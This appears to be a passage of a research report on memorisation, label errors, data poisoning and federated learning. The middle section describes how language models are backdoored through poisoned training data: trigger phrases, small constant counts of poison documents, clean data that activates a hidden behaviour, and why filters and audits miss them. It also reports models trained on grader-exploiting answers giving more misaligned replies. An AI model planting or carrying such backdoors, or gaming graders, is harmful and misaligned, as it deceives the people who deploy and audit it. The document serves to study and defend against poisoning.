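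They then trained image networks to add up the values of three pictures. Most of the training pictures were ordinary digits, but ten were characters from other alphabets, each assigned a value from 0 to 9 and shown only once. The test examples combined two of these characters. A network that processed the pictures separately and added the results had a test loss of 0.18. When the researchers prevented memorisation with a strong penalty on large parameters, the test loss rose to 2.87, although the training loss was only 0.02.

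The network's design mattered even more. A network that mixed the three pictures from its first layer onward had a test loss of about 23 with or without memorisation. The test reused the ten character images from training, so it measured performance on new combinations of those images, not on new drawings of the characters.

Zhou, Ma and Ge note that memorisation can hurt when the rare features have wrong labels. In the addition task, a network that learned the wrong value for one character would get the wrong total for every combination that included it.

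### How memorised errors can reverse the usual relation

Models with higher in-distribution accuracy are usually more accurate after a shift too. But Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that pooling different kinds of shifted examples can create this pattern. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that memorised label errors can reverse it, so that the models with the highest in-distribution accuracy are the least accurate after a shift.

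They attribute this to nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task, such as specks in a photograph. The useful features of a mislabelled picture point to its true label, so a network can fit the wrong label only by relying on nuisance features that distinguish the picture from others. Fitting many errors makes the network sensitive to many such features. This may do little harm on held-out data, but a shift that changes those features can change the network's answers.

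In the first experiment, Sanyal and colleagues trained networks of different widths to classify handwritten digits as less than 5 or not. They flipped some of the training labels at random and coloured the digits so that colour was partly linked to the label. They trained each network until it fitted every training label, then tested it on correctly labelled digits with a weaker link between colour and label. Networks with higher in-distribution accuracy also had higher accuracy on the shifted digits when few training labels were wrong, but lower accuracy on them when many were wrong. This reversal appeared even though the networks were trained by averaging the losses over two sets of digits with different colour links, a method meant to make them robust to such a shift.

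The second experiment used satellite images of five kinds of place or object. In 90% of the training images, the label matched the geographic region in a fixed pattern, and Sanyal and colleagues added label noise with probability 0.5. The shifted test images came from a later period. They trained about 400 models in total, with different architectures, widths and training settings:

| Training labels | Link between region and label | Did the models fit every training label? | Relation between in-distribution and shifted accuracy |
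|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Yes | Yes | Positive |
| Noisy | Yes | Yes | Negative |
| Noisy | Yes | No | Positive, but weaker than with clean labels |
| Noisy | No | Not stated | Almost none |

The relation therefore reversed on these images only when the data had both label noise and a misleading link between region and label. Sanyal and colleagues suggest that a network learns the easy regional pattern first and then treats harder, useful features as nuisance features.

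Stopping training early restored the positive relation, but the models that did not fit every label also included narrower networks and networks with stronger regularisation (penalties that discourage complex solutions), so the comparison does not isolate the effect of early stopping.

When some labels are wrong, more training data can make a model less accurate under distribution shift. Sanyal and colleagues simulated data with one useful feature, 299 nuisance features and 20% wrong labels. Larger training sets raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered accuracy on shifted data. With clean labels, both rose. At a fixed noise rate, a larger dataset contains more errors to memorise. At 20%, a set of 300 has 60 and a set of 3,000 has 600. As the dataset grew, the classifier put weight on more nuisance features. Stronger regularisation improved both accuracies, but at every strength tested,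 larger noisy datasets still gave lower accuracy on shifted data.

These experiments show that a reversal is possible, but not how often it happens in practice. The researchers added the wrong labels themselves, and noise with probability 0.5 is far heavier than in most standard benchmarks.

### The theorem and a worked example

Sanyal and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the errors that a shift causes in a linear classifier. The classifier computes a score Σ wᵢxᵢ and predicts the positive class if the score is above zero. Suppose q of its nuisance features have non-zero weights. The shift adds a random amount δᵢ to each nuisance feature, independently, with mean νᵢ and a spread limited by σ. The useful features don't change. The theorem needs three conditions, with the sums taken over the q nuisance features:

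1. **Bounded sensitivity.** Each of the q weights has a size between τ and M.
2. **Negative alignment.** On average, the shift pushes the score down: −Σ wᵢνᵢ ≥ γ Σ |wᵢ| for some γ > 0.
3. **Small margin.** The highest score that any input receives before the shift, C, is at most τγq.

Any input that the classifier puts in the positive class then crosses to the negative class with probability at least

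1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = q(τγ − C/q)² / (2σ²M²).

Take τ = M = 0.1, γ = 0.3, σ = 1 and C = 1. With 50 nuisance weights, C/q is 0.02, so

Γ = 50 × (0.03 − 0.02)² / (2 × 0.01) = 0.25,

and the guaranteed probability of misclassification is 1 − e^(−0.25), or 22%. With 100 nuisance weights, C/q is 0.01 and Γ is 2, so the guarantee rises to 86%. With 33 or fewer, the third condition fails and the theorem guarantees nothing.

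The number of weights, q, matters so much because their small effects add up. Each weight lowers the score by 0.03 on average, so 50 weights lower it by 1.5 and 100 lower it by 3. The random variation around these averages grows only with the square root of q, from about 0.7 to 1. The bound is also conservative. If the shift is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, an input with a score of 1 has a 76% chance of changing class with 50 weights and a 98% chance with 100.

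### What the conditions leave out

The three conditions apply to a classifier that has already been trained, and the theorem does not prove that training on noisy labels produces a classifier that meets them. A separate result partly addresses this by showing that a particular linear method gives at least one nuisance feature a large weight when it fits noisy labels, but the first condition sets a minimum for every non-zero nuisance weight. Neither result covers neural networks.

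The second condition is the hardest to reconcile with a benign shift. Sanyal and colleagues designed their simulated shift to cause errors by moving each nuisance feature in the direction that lowered the trained classifier's score. As they turned the shift towards a right angle with the weights, the relation between the two accuracies became positive again. Direction also makes a large difference in the worked example. With 100 weights and a normal shift, an input with a score of 1 changes class 98% of the time, but only about 17% of the time if each feature's mean still moves by 0.3 but up or down at random.

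The theorem also covers only one side of the decision boundary. A shift that lowers every score makes the classifier miss positive cases but moves negative cases further onto the correct side. Overall accuracy therefore depends on the mix of classes. Sanyal and colleagues extend the result to mixtures of shifts, in which some push positive cases across the boundary and others push negative cases across it.

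### When memorising helps and when it harms

The findings on rare cases and label errors are compatible because they concern different situations. Feldman and Zhang used benchmarks with mostly correct labels and test data from the same distribution as the training data. Sanyal and colleagues added many wrong labels and changed the distribution.

At the same noise rate, memorising a label can help when that kind of case is rare and harm when it is common. Suppose there are two possible labels and 10% of the recorded labels are wrong. If a kind of case appears only once, memorising its label gives the right answer for that kind 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If a kind appears 100 times, about ten of its labels are wrong, but the model can learn the right answer from the rest. Memorising the errors gains nothing and may make the model rely on nuisance features.

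Held-out accuracy can understate both the benefit of memorising rare cases and the harm of memorising label errors. The benefit grows if a subpopulation shift makes the rare cases more common, and the harm can stay small until the nuisance features change.

Memorising examples does not always help, however, even when their labels are correct. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of pictures of cows and camels in which most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. A model first learns to tell the animals apart by the background, which gives the wrong answer for the few cows on sand. To fit those pictures, the model must learn what a cow looks like, unless they have distinctive details by which it can memorise each one. The training loss falls to zero either way, but once the model has memorised the pictures, training no longer pushes it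 to learn what cows look like, and it will mistake new cows on sand for camels.

Bayat and colleagues simulated this with 90% of the training examples following the misleading pattern, and proved a similar result for a linear model. Their result differs from Feldman's because the memorised details belong to one picture, so they don't help the model recognise other cows on sand.

They also tested a remedy that gives more weight to examples a model gets wrong when it has not trained on them. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, accuracy in the worst group rose from 47.2% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 92.4%. The remedy would probably also give more weight to mislabelled examples, because a model that has not trained on them will usually predict a label different from the recorded one. Developers should therefore check for label errors before using the remedy.

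### Estimating label errors and memorisation

The simplest way to estimate the rate of label errors is to have experts relabel a random sample without seeing the original labels. If they find 20 errors in 400 examples, the estimated rate is 5%, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. Rare groups need their own samples, since errors tend to be more common in difficult cases.

The effect of label errors on accuracy depends on their type as well as their rate. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) tested models that classify items with the help of labelled examples from a pool. Randomly relabelling 30% of the pool lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points, compared with 7.0 when the wrong labels were easy to confuse with the right ones.

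Training curves can provide a second estimate of the noise rate, because networks often learn general patterns before they memorise errors. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026), simple networks trained on data with 20% label noise predicted the true label for 96% of the mislabelled examples after five passes through the data. Their accuracy on the recorded labels was then close to 80%, the share that the noise had left unchanged. A plateau in this accuracy suggests a noise rate only if the task is easy enough for the network to get nearly all the clean examples right. Accuracy on clean test data peaked after three to six passes, and memorisation began after about ten to twelve, which supports stopping early.

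This order does not always hold. On the arithmetic tasks in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), networks learned the wrong training labels faster than the right ones, and became accurate on new problems only long after they had fitted all the labels. Early stopping would have prevented them from learning the task. Developers should therefore choose the stopping point with a validation set whose labels they have checked.

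Developers can find individual label errors by ranking examples by their loss early in training. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) found that the loss separated wrong labels from right ones after two passes through the data but not after forty, when the network had fitted 99% of the wrong labels. After forty passes, a label-swap score, which flags an example when an alternative label scores higher than the recorded one, still separated most of the wrong labels from the right ones. Across 19 noisy settings, the alternative was the true label for a median of 73% of the wrong labels, so a person should check these suggestions before accepting them.

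Developers can estimate memorisation scores with far fewer models than Feldman and Zhang used. With 100 models, each trained on a random 70% of the data, about 70 will have seen a given example and 30 will not. The standard error of its score is then at most about 0.11, which is small enough to tell a score near 0 from one near 0.8. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) instead saves computation by measuring memorisation only for the hardest 5% of training examples.

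Other substitutes need only one training run. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses the cumulative sample loss, which is the average loss on an example over all T passes:

CSL(i) = (1/T) Σₜ ℓ(fₜ(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where fₜ is the model after pass t. A high value means that the model was slow to learn the example. A related measure counts how often the model classifies an example correctly during training. According to Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, its rank correlation with a score based on repeated retraining is 0.85. Retraining only the last layer of a network is much less reliable. When Feldman and Zhang tried this on CIFAR-100, they found 38 examples with memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks.

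None of these scores is enough on its own to distinguish a rare case from a wrong label. According to the survey by Li, Luo and colleagues, separately trained models tend to agree more on genuine rare cases than on outliers, and adversarial changes reduce accuracy less on the rare cases. These differences can help decide which examples to review first, but someone who knows the subject should make the final decision.

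If the reviewer cannot determine the right label, removing the example is usually safer than keeping a label that is probably wrong. In *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, wrong labels reduced accuracy by 13.1 percentage points more than deleting the same examples did. But deleting the last correct example of a class reduced accuracy by 10.1 points more than deleting the second-to-last, and automatically removing examples whose labels disagreed with the model's predictions did not help. Reviewers should therefore be most careful with examples that have few others like them.

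A final check is to compare a model from early in training with one that has fitted every label, using test data with verified labels and scoring common cases, rare cases and data from a changed distribution separately. If the fully trained model is better on rare cases and no worse on the shifted data, memorisation is probably helping. If it is better on held-out data from the original distribution but worse on the shifted data, it may have memorised errors or misleading details. Stopping early could then help, but correcting the labels is better if the early model is much worse on rare cases.

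## Deliberately manipulated training data

Wrong labels usually get into a dataset by accident, but someone can also poison the dataset by planting bad examples on purpose. Some poisoning makes the model worse overall. Other poisoning adds a hidden behaviour, called a backdoor, that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a name, a phrase or a mark in the corner of a picture. Without the trigger, the model behaves as usual.

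### Poisoning that lowers overall accuracy

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much general damage grows with the amount of poison. They trained language models on text in which they had corrupted a fraction ε of the tokens, and compared each with a matching model that had seen only clean text. Their measure was perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. On clean test data, the relative increase roughly followed a power law:

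P_poisoned / P_clean − 1 ≈ C ε^a,

where the exponent a was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time.

This is surprising because a smooth training problem gives an exponent of 2. A small amount of poison moves the best parameters by a distance proportional to ε, and the loss near its minimum rises with the square of that distance. Halder and colleagues propose that heavy tails cause the difference. Raising the limit at which training clips extreme values keeps more of the signal from rare genuine examples but also gives the poison more influence.

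This trade-off can be solved exactly in a linear model. With a tail index of 3 and the best choice of limit, damage grows as the amount of poison raised to the power 0.6 if the number of parameters stays in proportion to the number of examples, and to the power of about 1.33 if examples are far more plentiful. Removing nine-tenths of the poison then reduces the damage by a factor of about 4 in the first case and 22 in the second, compared with 100 in the smooth case. It is a hypothesis that real language models behave similarly, but the result suggests that partial cleaning may help less than developers expect.

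A developer can at least see this kind of damage by testing on clean data. A backdoor is much harder to see.

### Why held-out tests miss a trigger

Suppose an assistant goes wrong on 72% of prompts that contain a certain first name and behaves normally on all others. If 0.1% of test prompts contain the name, each prompt has a chance of 0.001 × 0.72 = 0.00072 of showing the failure. The probability that a test of 1,000 prompts shows no failure is

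(1 − 0.00072)^1,000 ≈ 0.49.

About half of all such tests therefore find nothing. Most of the others find one or two failures, which look like ordinary mistakes.

Now suppose the share of prompts containing the name rises to 5%. The assistant then fails on 0.05 × 0.72 = 3.6% of all prompts, 50 times the expected rate in the test. This shift could have a benign cause, such as the company launching in a country where the name is common or starting to put each user's name at the top of the prompt. Ordinary users would then trigger the weakness that the attacker created.

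This can happen only if the trigger occurs naturally. A random string of characters will be about as rare after the launch as before it, so a backdoor triggered by one is dangerous mainly because someone who knows the string could use it.

Held-out data can also hide a backdoor when developers take it from a poisoned dataset. The poisoned examples in it have the attacker's answers marked as correct, so the model's score goes up when it reproduces them.

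### The argument that accuracy and security conflict

El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that developers cannot make large models both highly accurate and secure against poisoning, because accuracy depends on three things that also make poisoning easier.

- **User-generated data.** English Wikipedia has about 4 billion words, whereas a billion people who each write 300 words a day produce about 10^15 words in a decade. Nobody can verify text on that scale, and some of its authors are fake accounts.
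- **Memorisation in high dimension.** The most accurate models have very many parameters and fit their training data closely, including the rare examples discussed in the previous section. They can fit poisoned examples in the same way.
- **Heterogeneous users.** Honest people complete a sentence such as "the greatest tennis player of all time is" with different names. When honest answers vary this much, a poisoner's answers don't stand out.

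High dimension also makes honest users look more different than they are. If a user supplies m examples and the model has d parameters, the user's average gradient differs from its true value by a distance of about σ√(d/m) through chance alone, where σ is the standard deviation of each coordinate across examples. With a billion parameters and 1,000 examples, this distance is about 1,000σ.

The mathematical part of the argument is a lower bound on robust mean estimation. Each of N users supplies a vector, such as a gradient, of length at most Δ. Of these users, f are poisoners, who may supply any vector within that limit, and fewer than half of all users are poisoners. An algorithm has to estimate the mean of the honest vectors without knowing who is honest. The bound makes no assumption about how the honest vectors are distributed, so a guarantee has to hold for every possible set of them.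 No algorithm can then guarantee an error below

fΔ / (N − f).

An example with ten users, one of them a poisoner, shows why. Nine users supply −1 and one supplies +1, so Δ = 1. If the poisoner supplied the +1, the honest mean is −1. If the poisoner supplied a −1, the honest users supplied eight −1s and one +1, and their mean is −7/9. The algorithm receives the same ten numbers in both cases, but the honest means are 2/9 apart. Any estimate is therefore off by at least 1/9, the value given by the formula, in one of the cases.

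El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect Δ to grow like √d. For a model with 10^12 parameters and one malicious user in a thousand, the squared error is then at least about 10^6. This corresponds to an error of at least about 1,000, while the vectors can have a length of up to a million. An error of 1,000 is serious if the honest gradients mostly cancel out and leave a mean of length 1,000, but negligible if they mostly point in the same direction.

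Results about mean estimation matter for models because some learning tasks amount to estimating a mean. If the loss on each user's vector x is ‖θ − x‖², the best parameters θ are the mean of the vectors. A method that secured every learning task would have to secure this one too. This argument rules out a universal guarantee, but training a language model may still be easier than the worst case.

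### Whether the bound describes real training

El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that, as an exception, training can withstand poisoning when most users are honest and each supplies plenty of data from the same distribution. They consider such uniform data unrealistic for large models.

In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) call the earlier lower bounds on error for heterogeneous data "essentially vacuous" and say that they match experiments poorly. The assumptions behind those bounds exclude even ordinary least-squares regression. Allouah and colleagues replace those assumptions with a more realistic description of how users' data differ, prove a new lower bound, and give a method that attains it. The new bound is closer to experimental results, but some error remains unavoidable.

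Another reply is that real poisoners may be weaker than the theory assumes. Peng and Li (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, study shared training in which malicious participants can change only the labels of their data. They prove that if the participants' data differ enough, taking the ordinary mean of the vectors they send withstands this attack better than methods designed for attackers who can send arbitrary vectors. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026) extends the finding to networks without a central server, provided the network and the positions of the poisoned participants meet certain conditions.

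El-Mhamdi and colleagues partly answer this by citing a proof that, for certain linear and logistic regression problems, a poisoner who can write whole examples can do as much harm as one who can send any gradient. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether poisoners control only the labels or also the inputs, and anyone who publishes text on the web controls both.

### What data filtering achieves

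Developers filter web text before they train on it, mainly to remove poor writing, repetition and unwanted languages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated how well this removes text that outsiders have added to other people's web pages. Among pages whose added text had survived extraction, 28.8% passed a set of simple rules, 40.4% of those passed a language filter, and 47.1% of the rest passed a quality filter:

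0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 ≈ 5.5%.

The filters removed nearly 95% of the manipulated pages, but they also removed about 93% of similar pages with ordinary comments, so they barely distinguished manipulated pages from similar unmanipulated ones. These figures are for one openly published set of filters, and other developers' filters may do better or worse.

Later training can remove most of the effect of manipulated data. Graf and colleagues trained models on data in which 0.1% of the tokens favoured one company over a competitor. This raised the preference for that company by 19.0 percentage points in a model with 1.3 billion parameters and by 18.6 points in a model with 65 million. Instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of helpful replies, reduced the increase to 2.6 points in the larger model and 7.4 points in the smaller one.

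Filters can fail even when the defender knows what to look for. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 defences that work on the data alone, some of which assumed full knowledge of the manipulation. None reliably removed a hidden preference.

### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a small amount of poison can be harmful even in a huge dataset. El-Mhamdi and colleagues' bound might suggest that the extra data would dilute the poison, because it depends on the fraction of poisoners. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents that paired a trigger phrase with gibberish to each dataset.

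The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion. The backdoor did not work with 100 documents. Without the trigger, the models still wrote coherent text. In separate fine-tuning experiments, which trained an existing model further, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, and scores on standard benchmarks barely changed.

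When 0.00016% of the training data is poisoned, the lower bound on the error in mean estimation is only about Δ/600,000. But that bound applies to error in the overall mean, and a backdoor has to change the model only on inputs that contain the trigger. The poisoned documents resemble one of Feldman's rare subpopulations, so a model that can learn a rare kind of case from a few examples can probably learn the backdoor too.

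The figure of 250 is not a general safety threshold, because Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours and harder ones may need more examples. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors, and they did not test whether backdoors survive realistic safety training. In Draganov and colleagues' experiments, the effect depended on the percentage of poisoned data rather than the number of poisoned examples.

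### Homeopathic learning

In these studies, clean data at worst fails to remove a backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) reports cases in which adding clean data creates one.

In the main experiment, Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German. They then had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael and kept only replies that were lists of numbers, so these poisoned examples contained no German. The clean examples were similar lists that the same model had written for other users without the German instruction. They then fine-tuned fresh copies of the model and asked them everyday questions.

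A copy of the model trained on only 5,000 poisoned examples never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean examples, the model answered in German 72.0% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never if it mentioned another name or none. Extra training time does not explain the change, because training on the poisoned examples alone for as many steps still produced no German answers. Without clean data, even 100,000 poisoned examples led the model to answer in German at most 4.0% of the time.

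The proportion of poisoned examples also mattered. In datasets of 30,000 examples, German replies peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poisoned and fell to zero when all or none were. A second set of runs at 30% gave only 36.7%, so the height of the peak is uncertain. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the examples, German replies disappeared in every setting they tried.

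Hidden signals of this kind usually pass only between copies of the same model, so the researchers looked for the effect in data that no model had written. They paired 600 requests from Michael to name a bird with now-obsolete names from an 1838 book. The clean examples paired requests from James and Alice with names from the same book that people still use. After training on the obsolete names alone, the model answered general questions from Michael in a 19th-century manner 8.1% of the time. With 20,000 clean examples added, the rate was 71.9%, but it stayed low for users with other names. These rates are probably too high, because another model graded the answers leniently. When a person checked 220 answers that the grader had counted as 19th-century in related runs, only 55.5% showed a coherent 19th-century persona.

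The effect also appeared in a small image classifier. The poisoned examples were 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the label 7. The training data also included correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s without the patch. The trained network labelled 9.8% of new 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s with the patch as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data raised this rate to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 more 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it to 6.2%, so the kind of clean data matters as well as the amount.

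In another experiment, the poisoned examples showed answers that exploited the way a task was graded, under a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) that asked for such answers. After training on poisoned examples alone, 6.7% of the model's replies to unrelated questions under that prompt were misaligned, such as dangerous advice, compared with 4.3% before training. After training on a mixture that was 20% poisoned, the rate was 15.7%. Under a reworded prompt that did not ask for cheating, the rate still rose from 5.0% to 9.5%, so a harmless rewording can partly trigger a backdoor.

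### A regression model of the effect

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael) always appear together, so either could account for the trait (here, German). The task is a much stronger feature than a single name, so it can fit the data with a smaller coefficient, which the penalty favours. Everyday questions don't involve the task, so the trait stays hidden. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, which leaves the trigger as the only good explanation.

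Let t be the part of the trait that the regression attributes to the task and g the part that it attributes to the trigger, with the full trait equal to 1. The regression minimises

n_p(1 − t − g)² + q n_c t² + a t² + c g²,

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The penalties a and c apply to the task and the trigger, and a is much smaller than c. Setting both derivatives to zero gives

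g = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c)).

With a = 50 and c = 1,500, which Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, the results are:

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Match, q | Part attributed to the trigger, g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | – | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 0 | – | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 1 | 0.06 |

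The formula reproduces the main pattern. Adding more poisoned examples alone has no effect, and neither does adding unrelated clean data, but adding matching clean data has a large effect once there are enough poisoned examples.

Measurements inside Qwen3-8B fit this account. The researchers found the direction in which the model's internal state moves when someone tells it to answer in German. After training on 100,000 poisoned examples alone, the state moved 100 units in that direction for Michael and 51 units for other names. After training on the mixture, it moved 600 units for Michael and hardly at all for other names.

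The formula does not cover every case. Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model, learned to answer Michael in German from about 50,000 poisoned examples and no clean data. With only 500 poisoned examples, adding more clean data eventually weakened the effect in Qwen3-8B, apparently because many training batches then contained no poisoned examples. In the German experiment, the effect disappeared when plain gradient descent replaced the usual training algorithm.

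### Why auditing a dataset on its own is not enough

An auditor who read all 5,000 number lists and tested a model trained on them would find no German in either. The auditor might then approve the data, and a customer who mixed the lists with 100,000 similar ones would get a model with a backdoor. An audit of the customer's own data would find nothing because that data is clean.

Mixing the suspect data with whatever other data is available is an unreliable test. General instruction data produced no 19th-century persona, and it produced no German replies when it was the only clean data. In the experiment with harmful replies, however, one general instruction dataset raised the rate of such replies from 6.7% to 9.7%, compared with 15.7% for closely matching data.

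Nobody knows how often this happens in practice. Clarke and colleagues built the poisoned datasets themselves, fine-tuned two fairly small language models, and did not test pre-training. But a few clear cases are enough to show that a dataset that is harmless on its own can cause harm when mixed with other data.

### Checks for an evaluator

The evaluator should know who supplied each part of the data, when, and whether outsiders could have altered it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call for ways to certify data providers, and Graf and colleagues suggest flagging pages that accept text from unverified visitors. Good records also help evaluators find triggers. If a name, template or tag appears throughout one supplier's data and nowhere else, a model can learn to associate it with that supplier's peculiarities. Clarke and colleagues propose removing or standardising such features before mixing sources,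 though they have not tested this.

A test that targets a specific input feature, such as a rare trigger, needs few prompts. If a model fails on 72% of prompts with the trigger, three such prompts have a 98% chance (1 − 0.28³) of producing at least one failure. A random test in which 0.1% of prompts contain the trigger would need about 4,200 prompts for a 95% chance of producing a failure. The evaluator can ask the same questions with and without each feature, so that any difference comes from the feature.

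Testing many features produces false alarms. Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 features with ten prompts each and flags any feature with three or more failures. If ordinary prompts fail 4% of the time, the test will flag about six harmless features by chance, and a second round of prompts can rule out most of them. The test would miss a trigger that causes failures 72% of the time about once in a thousand tests. This method cannot find a trigger that nobody thinks to test, but the triggers most likely to cause failures after a benign shift are common names, phrases and formats, which an evaluator can list.

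**Retraining on mixtures.** The evaluator should train one model on the new data alone, one on the existing data alone and several on both together, then run the sliced tests on all of them. One mixture should use the proportions planned for the final model, and the others should vary them because the effect can peak at an intermediate share of new data. The batch size and training algorithm should match the real run, and each mixture needs several runs because results vary between runs.

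If a behaviour appears only in the mixtures, the evaluator can remove the suspected trigger from every example and retrain. If the behaviour then disappears, the trigger was necessary for it. The sliced tests are worth repeating on the finished model, since later training can weaken a backdoor without removing it.

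## Training data from many separate sources

Data from separate sources differ even when every source is honest. Hospitals treat different patients, for example, and people write the same digit differently. Researchers call these differences heterogeneity. Because of them, a model may be less accurate for sources that contributed no training data, and an unusual source can be hard to tell from a faulty or malicious one.

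Much of the research on this problem concerns federated learning, which trains one model on data that stays with its owners. A server sends the current model to a group of clients, such as phones or hospitals. Each client trains the model on its own data for a few steps and returns the change in the parameters, called its update. The server averages the updates, usually giving more weight to clients with more data, and applies the average to the model before the next round. Because the server never receives the examples, it cannot directly check the data for wrong labels or outliers.

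### Accuracy for clients that took no part in training

Many of the phones that receive a model may never have helped to train it. Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?*, treat the clients as random draws from a population P, where each client c has its own data distribution D_c. If M clients take part in training and all clients count equally, three average losses describe the model:

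L_train = (1/M) Σ_c (average loss on the training examples of client c)

L_seen = (1/M) Σ_c (expected loss on new examples from D_c)

L_new = expected loss on new examples from a client drawn at random from P.

The differences between them are

out-of-sample gap = L_seen − L_train,

participation gap = L_new − L_seen.

The out-of-sample gap is the drop in performance from training examples to new examples from the same clients, and the participation gap is the further drop from those clients to new ones. If all clients had the same data distribution, the participation gap would be zero.

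Developers can estimate both gaps with a three-way split:

1. Hold out 20% of the clients at random, so that none of their data enters training.
2. Hold out 20% of the examples of each remaining client.
3. Train the model on all the other examples.
4. Measure its performance separately on the training examples, the held-out examples of participating clients, and the data of the held-out clients.

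With 100 clients and 500 examples each, holding out 20 clients and a fifth of the examples from the other 80 leaves 32,000 training examples, 8,000 test examples from the training clients, and 10,000 from new clients. The usual random split of examples leaves no new clients to test on. A split by client alone measures the total loss of performance but not how much of it comes from the change of clients.

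Yuan and colleagues applied the split to six tasks. The first two use handwriting grouped by writer. The next two, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, have no natural clients, so the researchers built some by grouping similar pictures. The last two use text from Shakespeare and from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. The table shows accuracy in percent and the gaps in percentage points.

| Task | Training examples | New examples, same clients | New clients | Out-of-sample gap | Participation gap |
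|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100.0 | 99.6 | 98.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Handwritten digits and letters | 91.8 | 86.3 | 85.4 | 5.5 | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.5 | 83.3 | 81.6 | 14.2 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.8 | 57.2 | 54.2 | 42.6 | 3.0 |
| Next character, Shakespeare | 58.8 | 56.5 | 56.2 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Next word, Stack Overflow | 26.4 | 25.5 | 25.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The participation gap was much smaller than the out-of-sample gap on most tasks, but it was larger on the digits, where the error rate rose from 0.4% to 1.1% for new writers. The participation gap remained when the researchers trained ordinary centralised models on the same examples, ranging from 0.4 to 4.3 points. The three-way split is therefore just as useful to a developer who has collected data from many hospitals on a single computer.

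An average can also hide larger drops in accuracy for some clients. For digits and letters, accuracy at the 25th percentile was 82.1% among participating clients and 78.6% among new ones, a gap of 3.5 points compared with an average gap of 0.9. For digits, accuracy at the 5th percentile was 100% among participating clients and 91.7% among new ones, although that difference may represent a single mistake in twelve digits. On CIFAR-100, however, new clients at the 5th percentile did almost as well as participating ones, and the largest differences were among clients with higher accuracy.

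Small gaps are hard to measure when there are few clients. If accuracy varies between clients with a standard deviation of 10 points, then with 20 held-out clients and 80 participating ones the standard error of the gap is

10 × √(1/20 + 1/80) = 2.5 points.

Collecting more examples from the same clients barely reduces this error, so it is better to repeat the split with different clients held out.

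Recruiting more clients narrows the gap. In another experiment on the digits, Yuan and colleagues kept the total amount of training data fixed and varied how many clients supplied it, from 5% of clients with 128 examples each to 80% with 8 each. Accuracy was higher with more clients, both on new examples from participating clients and on new clients. A developer with a fixed labeling budget should therefore spread the labels over many sources.

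The held-out clients come from the same population as the training clients, so this is a mild test. A hospital in another country may differ from the training hospitals more than they differ from one another, and the participation gap would then be smaller than the loss of accuracy there.

### How artificial clients hide the gap

Many experiments on federated learning use standard datasets that aren't divided by client, so researchers split the data among simulated clients. They usually give each client a different mix of labels. With handwritten digits, one client may receive mostly 3s and 7s and another mostly 0s.

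Yuan and colleagues compared this method with grouping the same handwritten digits by writer. The artificial clients differed more in their mix of labels but showed almost no participation gap. This is because a client with mostly 3s and 7s has digits from many writers, so holding it out does not remove a style of handwriting from the training data the way holding out a writer does.

The researchers also estimated the entropy of each client's data, a measure of how varied it is. It averaged about 48 nats for the artificial clients and 44 for the natural ones, which roughly means that an artificial client's data is spread over e⁴, or about 55, times as many possible pictures as a natural client's. Each artificial client already resembles the whole population, so a few of them are enough to represent it.

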